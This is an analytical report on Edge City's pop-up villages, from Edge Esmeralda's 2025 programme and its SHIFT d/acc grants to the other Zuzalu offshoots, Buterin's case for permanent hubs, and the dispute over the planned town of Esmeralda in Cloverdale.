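Edge Esmeralda's 2025 programme lists 15 tracks, apart from the demo days in the last week. Multiplying each track by the number of days it ran gives a rough idea of the balance:

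| Subject | Tracks | Track-days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns, farming and education | 3 | 19 | 27% |
| Health, neurotechnology and consciousness | 4 | 18 | 26% |
| Protocols, governance and crypto | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| Progress, hardware and short talks | 3 | 11 | 16% |
| AI | 2 | 5 | 7% |
| d/acc | 1 | 5 | 7% |
| **Total** | **15** | **70** | **100%** |

In the narrow sense, AI safety means keeping powerful AI systems from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. No track had this as its main subject. Counting all of Truth-Seeking AI as safety work gives 4 of 70 track-days, or about 6%. Adding all of d/acc week raises the share to 13%, which is too high because much of that week was about other things.

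The village was mainly about health, places to live and new institutions, with some AI. The table may understate the amount of AI, because it leaves out the sessions that participants added themselves, and AI also came up in the tracks on neurotechnology and consciousness. But only one of the 46 people on an early list of speakers and attendees published by the organisers, Tom Conerly of Anthropic, worked at a leading AI company.

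For 2026, the clearest sign of AI work is the Inflection Fellowship, the new name for the Edge City Fellowship. Edge City's *Announcing the Inflection Fellowship 2026 at Edge Esmeralda* describes a free month for people under 25, co-organised with Long Journey Ventures. Edge City's *Introducing the 2026 Inflection Fellows* (2026) presents six founders working on human–computer interaction, machine learning and healthcare. The projects it mentions include a social digital camera and a new kind of AI canvas, but none are about AI governance or safety. Edge Esmeralda's website listed the 2025 tracks alongside the 2026 dates and prices, so it doesn't show whether d/acc had its own week again.

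### SHIFT Grants

The organisers launched SHIFT Grants to pay for d/acc projects in six fields: biosecurity, cyber defence, information resilience, physical resilience, neurotechnology and social technology. The interest form announced more than $200,000 in initial funding. A newsletter from the investment firm O'Shaughnessy Ventures, *a couple of fellowshipgrant opportunities*, listed micro grants of $5,000 to $15,000 and development grants of $20,000 to $40,000.

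The announced SHIFT fund of $200,000 can pay for 40 of the smallest grants or five of the largest. An even split among six fields would give each about $33,000, less than one large development grant. That amount could pay for a prototype or a few months of somebody's time, but hardly for a clinical trial. Protocol Labs' neurotechnology summit at the same village advertised awards of $10,000 to $500,000, so its largest award would be two and a half times the SHIFT fund.

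Edge City's home page links to an introduction of the first cohort, but the page itself gives no names, amounts or results. A list of what each project promised, received and delivered would be useful evidence. Even a successful project would not show that the village mattered, since the organisers could give out the same grants without running a village.

### From Patagonia to Buenos Aires

In autumn 2025, d/acc was also the subject of a ten-day residency at Edge City's village in San Martín de los Andes, Argentina. The hosts were human.tech, a project of the digital-identity group Holonym, and Universal Profiles, a project for blockchain-based accounts. human.tech's announcement listed 14 people as signed up. Participants had to buy a village ticket, discounted by 20%, and pay $300 for a shared room or $600 for a private one.

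The residents were to look for local problems that decentralised technology could help with, build prototypes and present them at the end. The Holonym Foundation promised two projects grants in crypto tokens but did not name an amount. Ten days in one place is useful for building prototypes, but a hacker house could have provided that too.

The residency's organisers wanted to continue the work at Devconnect, an Ethereum gathering in Buenos Aires. *D/acc Community Hub Proposal* (El Damaty, Nihal and Vidal, 2025) described a space where developers would map defensive technologies and check existing projects for risks. Devconnect turned it down as a separate hub because space was limited, and suggested joining a group that had proposed a hub on pop-ups and permanent communities.

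### The case for bringing people together

Edge City responds to doubts about results by arguing that technology changes quickly while institutions change slowly, so people need places to try new ways of doing things. It also argues that a village's fixed end date makes people hurry to finish what they are building. Both claims are plausible, and some of a village's benefits would be hard to count, such as a company started by two people who met at dinner there three years earlier.

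Some participants say they could not have held certain meetings without Edge City. Laura Deming, who founded the cryopreservation company Until, says this of a longevity workshop with top researchers, and Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, says it of a discussion on neurotechnology. Both are well placed to know, but Edge City chose their quotations for its own website. The quotations also don't cover what came of the meetings, and neither is about AI safety.

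Edge City counts more than 12,000 participants and "hundreds of projects & experiments", but these totals measure activity, so they don't help much in judging the villages. Its list of projects "born, incubated, or iterated on" at its villages includes Zupass, which 0xPARC built for Zuzalu, and NODES, whose founders hosted d/acc week. That heading is so broad that a reader can't tell whether a village started a project, improved it or only hosted it.

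Edge City could gather better evidence at little expense by asking every fellow and grant recipient a year later what they had finished and who had helped. It could ask the same questions of the fellowship applicants it narrowly rejected. The groups would be small at first, since only 12 fellows are planned each year, but after five years there would be 60 to compare with the rejected applicants. The selected fellows might have done better even without the fellowship.

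## Moving the model to other places and making it last

Zuzalu's first successor was ZuConnect, held in Istanbul in November 2023. Leger helped build it, according to Network School's *Edge City*. It came just before that year's Devconnect, also in Istanbul, so many likely guests were already going there. Edge City later copied this timing. Its villages in Thailand and Patagonia each ended a few days before an Ethereum conference in the same country.

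At the end of 2023, Buterin decided against building one central Zuzalu community. He told Green Pill that he instead encouraged people to start their own projects and expected them to diverge. Edge City was one of those projects.

### Where Edge City went

| Event | Dates | Size, where known | Edge City's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crecimiento, Argentina | 2024, before Lanna | about 6,900, by subtraction | Helped to start it |
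| Lanna, Chiang Mai, Thailand | 10 October–10 November 2024 | about 800 | Ran it with a local host |
| SXSW festival, Texas | 1–7 March 2025 | unknown | Ran it |
| South Africa | 3–12 April 2025 | 196 on the main day | Ran it |
| Bhutan | 14–21 September 2025 | unknown | Ran it |
| Patagonia, Argentina | 18 October–15 November 2025 | unknown | Ran it with outside hosts |

Chiang Mai already had many remote workers and shared houses for them. Edge City's local host, John Ho, runs two of these houses with his wife. *Hundreds of tech experts arrive for a month long Edge City Lanna*, in Chiang Mai Citylife, reported that Ho expected 300 to 600 people to stay for the entire month. Only about 200 had done so in Healdsburg that June, so if Ho was right, Lanna was much closer to Buterin's idea of a place where people live. The magazine also reported that the Ethereum Foundation funded the village,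 but Edge City's public tax return can't be used to check this because it leaves out donors' names.

Crecimiento developed differently, because Edge City only helped to start it and local organisers kept it going. It is one of the most durable results outside California. Buterin counts it among the movement's few permanent sites, and in late 2025 it was one of the groups behind ETHCon Buenos Aires, which drew more than 4,000 people according to the Ethereum Foundation (2025).

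The trips to South Africa and Bhutan were closer to scouting. Edge City's *Builder Day* presented the ten days in South Africa as groundwork for a possible "flagship village in 2026", but that village does not appear to have taken place. The Bhutan trip lasted eight days and included a half-day forum where visitors met local leaders.

Bhutan did lead to a mentoring project. In spring 2026 Edge City began sending mentors to Gelephu Mindfulness City, a special administrative region announced by Bhutan's king, to work with Pelsung, a national programme for promising young people. *Nodes Digest #10*, NS Nodes' newsletter on network states, described this as Edge City's first government partnership. Only one mentor was about to arrive at the time, so the announcement provides little evidence of results.

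The organisers chose San Martín de los Andes, a lakeside mountain town, for Patagonia after asking the Argentine Ethereum group SEED about the local community. Edge City built the whole month there around residencies, which had been an addition to the village in Healdsburg. In each residency, a group of 5 to 50 people lived and worked together on a shared theme.

This gives a newcomer a small group to join, which should help with the late-arrival problem Kosters had noticed in Healdsburg, but it can also keep people apart. Adam Willems, who visited in the last week for Future Nexus' *Fintech from The Edge* (2025), heard from an Edge City source that a residency on digital citizenship had plenty of theory and little technology, while the human.tech residency had the opposite problem, and that the two groups had hardly interacted. Willems was a guest of human.tech, but his account isn't flattering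 to anyone. He also saw people turn up for a presentation on an off-grid "supreme nation" after its leaders had cancelled the talk at the last minute.

In 2026 the organisers went back to Healdsburg and tried AI agents. NS Nodes' *Nodes Digest #16* reported plans to give everyone who stayed more than a day a personal agent to help with schedules, introductions, dinners and community decisions. The organisers promised to release the code. They also stated their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards, so this experiment was better designed than most of what earlier villages had tried.

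### Checking the 12,000

Edge City's charity claimed over 9,000 participants in three villages in 2024. Network School's profile gives 11,000 in seven villages by 2025, and Edge City's own site now gives 12,000 in eight villages on four continents.

The 12,000 total roughly adds up. The 9,000 plus the 850 people at Edge Esmeralda 2025 makes 9,850, which leaves about 2,150 for Patagonia and the shorter events. But about 6,900 of the 12,000, or 57%, must have come to Crecimiento. Without it, the total is about 5,100. People who attended several villages were probably counted more than once.

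The village count is also generous. Edge City's claim of villages on four continents is true only if its ten-day visit to South Africa, its only known event in Africa, counts as a village. But the same web page describes the villages as "monthlong". Edge City ran four events of that length in 2024 and 2025: two in Healdsburg, one in Chiang Mai and one in San Martín. The three with published counts had 2,950 participants in total.

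### The other Zu villages

More than 20 villages inspired by Zuzalu started within 18 months, according to Gitcoin's *Zuzalu and Pop-Up Cities* (2026). Some of their money came from a 2024 grants programme. Slides for a community meeting, *Town Hall + ETH 10yr anniversary* (2025), list two rounds, each with 166.5 ether for events and 83.5 ether for technology. The total of 500 ether was worth about $1.5 million at $3,000 per ether, a typical price in 2024.

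The programme used quadratic funding, which rewards projects for having many supporters. In its standard form, the method works like this:

1. Take the square root of each donation to a project.
2. Add the square roots together and square the sum.
3. Subtract the donations themselves. The result is the project's claim on the shared pool.
4. If the claims exceed the pool, reduce them all in proportion.

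Suppose 100 people give $1 each to one village, and one person gives $100 to another. The first village's claim is 100² − 100 = $9,900, and the second's is 10² − 100 = $0. A cheat could donate through 100 fake accounts, so the method needs a reliable way to check that donors are different people.

The two event rounds made 46 grants, averaging about 7 ether, or $22,000 at the same price. Edge City spent $690,012 on its events that year, so a grant of this size could help a small village but not pay for a large one. The organisers still needed ticket sales, sponsors or their own money.

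No known public rule governs who may use the "Zu" name. ZuBerlin, ZuAfrique and Zuitzerland adopted it, while Edge City, The Mu and the longevity village Vitalia belong to the same movement but use other names. Visitors can therefore learn from the name where the idea came from, but not who runs the event or whether it is any good.

Several villages continued. The slides list The Mu, in Chiang Mai, as a recurring village. ZuBerlin announced a second edition for June 2025, and ZuAfrique's second was under way in spring 2026. Vitalia split in two, and one branch became Infinita. MegaZu and ZuThailand may have stopped after 2024. Devcon's *Building Pop-up Villages that Accelerate Real World Crypto Adoption* (2024), a talk by an Edge City co-founder, featured both, but neither is on the slides' short list of recurring villages. That list also leaves out ZuBerlin, so it may be incomplete.

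In autumn 2024, eight villages ran in Chiang Mai at about the same time. Buterin considers this the most sustainable way he has found to gather many people, since each group recruits only its own 30 to 300 guests. Afterwards, *How to Build in Chiang Mai* described "quiet, empty spaces" where the crowds had been, though a few people stayed to build something. By the end of 2025, a group called 4seas had two permanent sites there, one in the city and one on a mountain.

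### Why a village becomes a conference

In January 2026 the hosts of Green Pill told Buterin that many of these projects were drifting back to being "just a long and large conference". Buterin had made a similar complaint a month earlier in *Let a thousand societies bloom*, writing that villages were getting shorter, smaller and more generic, to the point that they differed little from ordinary conferences and hackerspaces.

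He blames the short stay for much of this. Short rentals are expensive, organisers new to a town negotiate badly, and they can't change the buildings much. Buterin admired ShanhaiWoo, another offshoot, for trying to give its venues character, but 40 days allowed for little more than paper and cardboard decorations.

The political experiments disappeared for a similar reason. Anyone who dislikes how the organisers run a month-long village can leave and start another, as happened at Vitalia, so nobody needs a new voting system. There is also little point in negotiating special laws with a government when they would apply for only 30 days.

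Edge City's record fits only part of the complaint. Its month-long villages lasted 29 to 32 days, half as long as Zuzalu, but they did not get shorter between 2024 and 2026, and they were no smaller than Zuzalu. The stronger evidence for drift is that most people at the 2024 Healdsburg village came for only part of the month, and that Edge City added several trips of ten days or less.

Buterin wants communities to have a culture as well as a mission. A shared interest may bring people together, but he thinks they stay because shared experiences have made them care about each other. Companies are already good at pursuing a mission, and he sees no reason to build a community that only does the same job less well. He also thinks a community with no mission is unhealthy.

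Buterin thinks a culture needs a physical place, so he now favours permanent sites. A group that cares about health could run a restaurant, and one that cares about resilience could install solar panels. A hub inside a city can be as small as its members like, but he thinks 100 people are too few elsewhere, judging by his stay in Próspera, where the only restaurant within walking distance had a limited menu. He prefers the size of Longyearbyen, an Arctic town whose 2,600 people support about ten restaurants, a school and a hospital.

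A permanent hub won't necessarily develop a culture. Buterin worries that hubs will become "glorified coworkingspaces", and one of his own examples, Frontier Tower in San Francisco, illustrates the risk. In early 2025, the 16-storey building advertised memberships for $120 to $190 a month, far less than a month at Edge Esmeralda. It offered co-working and a place to meet, with housing to follow later, so members wouldn't at first live together as they would in a village.

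His most ambitious remedy is a zone with some of its own laws. He would like such a zone to test compulsory liability insurance in place of much ordinary regulation. A clinic could offer a new treatment if an insurer agreed to pay for any harm. The insurer would set the safety conditions, weighing the customers it would lose by being too strict against the claims it would pay if it were too lax. Próspera is trying this, but the zone itself runs the only insurer, so the trial can't show whether competition between insurers produces sensible rules.

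Buterin doesn't expect village organisers to run such zones, because building a community and writing laws take different skills. A government could instead approve a community and admit the 100 to 1,000 people on the community's list. Edge City's work in Bhutan is a small step in this direction, since Edge City provides the people and the Bhutanese authorities run the zone.

Edge City's organisers want a "network city", in which people and ideas move between places and some temporary villages grow into permanent hubs. A month-long village lets them find out whether a place and a group suit each other, and it costs less than buying land first. Buterin describes the villages as a stepping stone to a fuller community.

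This is a good reason to try a village before building a town, but a weaker reason to hold one village after another. In a month, people can find out whether they enjoy eating together, but not how they would settle a dispute over school fees five years later. The trial is useful only if someone uses the results to build something that lasts. Outside California, the clearest candidates for that are Crecimiento and 4seas, neither of which Edge City runs.

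### What the host town gets

Critics also object that visitors use a town's scenery and cheap rents and give little back. Buterin answers that buying food and renting rooms already contributes, especially in the off-season. He concedes that deeper involvement is hard, because if one person in 10,000 shares a village's interests, a country of three million has only 300 such people, and few will live nearby. He recommends contacting people who have emigrated from the country and returning to the same place for years.

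The best evidence from a host outside California comes from San Martín. Willems had dinner with three residents who work in technology. They kept much of their savings in cryptocurrency because of Argentina's economic crisis, so they had more practical experience of it than many visitors. They thought Edge City would do the town some good. Local people had been able to show their skills, but many of the visitors hadn't seemed to notice.

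At one demo day, 50 locals presented civic projects in English. Someone Willems spoke to, who described the village as "nomad technocrat day care", said only about five Edge City participants came. This is one person's count of one event, but most participants seem to have missed a chance to meet the kind of builders they had travelled to Patagonia to find.

Other parts of the village involved Argentines more closely. Argentina Onchain, a two-week residency, was meant to find practical uses for blockchains in the country. In *Issue 45*, 0xmakereth (2025) describes joining a team at the residency to design an app in response to requests from local communities. Local people hosted another residency, Regen Haus, where Latin American residents got half off the village ticket. In Thailand, Edge City (2024) raised money for flood relief in Chiang Mai, but did not announce its tickets for Thai citizens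 until three days before the opening.

The evidence better supports the complaint that many visitors paid little attention to the people who already lived there than the more serious charge that they took more than they contributed. Proving that charge would require figures on rents, local spending and what happened to the projects afterwards, and nobody appears to have collected them. Healdsburg is the only host town where Edge City has made a serious attempt to meet Buterin's standard of returning for years.

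### A permanent town in Cloverdale

The most ambitious attempt to make a pop-up village permanent is Esmeralda, a town Devon Zuegel wants to build in Cloverdale, a city of about 9,000 people north of Healdsburg. Wilson reported in *Vision of Utopia* in autumn 2024 that Zuegel had been in talks to buy the land for the past year, so she was already negotiating when the first Edge Esmeralda opened that June.

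The site covers 266 acres and once held a sawmill, a hardboard factory and a gravel mine. Cloverdale approved a golf resort there about 20 years ago, but nobody built it. Zuegel's company proposes 605 homes on about 90 acres, along with a hotel and a park.

Zuegel (2024), in *On the edge of Esmeralda*, divides what she wanted to learn from the event into "hardware", meaning buildings and streets, and "software", meaning events and culture. The month in Healdsburg tested the software, since participants organised most of the programme themselves. Steuteville (2026), in *Chautauqua-like village proposed in California*, finds this the most interesting part of the project. He writes about New Urbanism, a movement for compact, walkable neighbourhoods, and can't recall another New Urbanist project that held an event this large before construction.

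The event was a much more limited test of the hardware. Visitors could show how far people will walk to dinner, but only in a town that other people had built over more than a century. Buying a ticket for a month also doesn't show that someone will buy a house. The event couldn't answer the questions that now matter most in Cloverdale, which are about soil, water and who will be able to afford the homes.

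Some residents, including local officials, are excited about the project and praise the company's outreach, according to KQED's *Can the Esmeralda Land Company Win Over the City of Cloverdale?* Others fear that it will put wealthy technology workers ahead of the people already there. The Healdsburg Tribune found that phrases such as "high-agency people" and "society incubators" did little to persuade sceptics at one public meeting. Healdsburg residents had already complained about similar language before the first village.

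The dispute over the soil is partly about which studies the city may rely on. Citizen Portal's machine-written meeting summary, *Residents urge new environmental review for Esmeralda; council to explain city process*, reports that residents objected to updating a 2009 environmental report instead of preparing a new one. Jennifer Sullivan, a resident, argued that Esmeralda was a "materially changed project" on contaminated land. Steuteville writes that a clean-up followed the mill's closure, but The Healdsburg Tribune reported that full remediation is still required before construction. Both can be true if the earlier clean-up was incomplete.

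Residents say Esmeralda would raise the city's water demand by 20%, according to Ground News' *Cloverdale Residents Pushing Back Against Esmeralda Development Project*. At 2.5 people per home, the 605 homes would add about 1,500 people, or 17% of the present population. The real number may be lower because 200 of the homes are apartments for older people, but the hotel would also use water, so 20% is plausible. A town spokesperson quoted in The Healdsburg Tribune replied that most of Cloverdale's water goes to lawns and irrigation, so the style of homes in Esmeralda should keep its use down. The project's water supply assessment, which the contracted engineering firm and two other engineers backed, has been approved. Residents may still not want to share the water, even if the supply is adequate on paper.

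The objection about affordable housing is harder to answer with an engineering report. Permanent neighbours also have more at stake than Healdsburg's residents did, because the Healdsburg visitors would have left after four weeks even if the village had gone badly. In Cloverdale, the company is asking for a 25-year development agreement, a new plan for the site and its own design standards. CP&DR, a California planning publication, reported that the land already had residential zoning, so the company needed no annexation or major zoning change.

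As of 26 August 2026, after three summers of Edge Esmeralda, the company held options on the land and was still seeking the city's permission to build.
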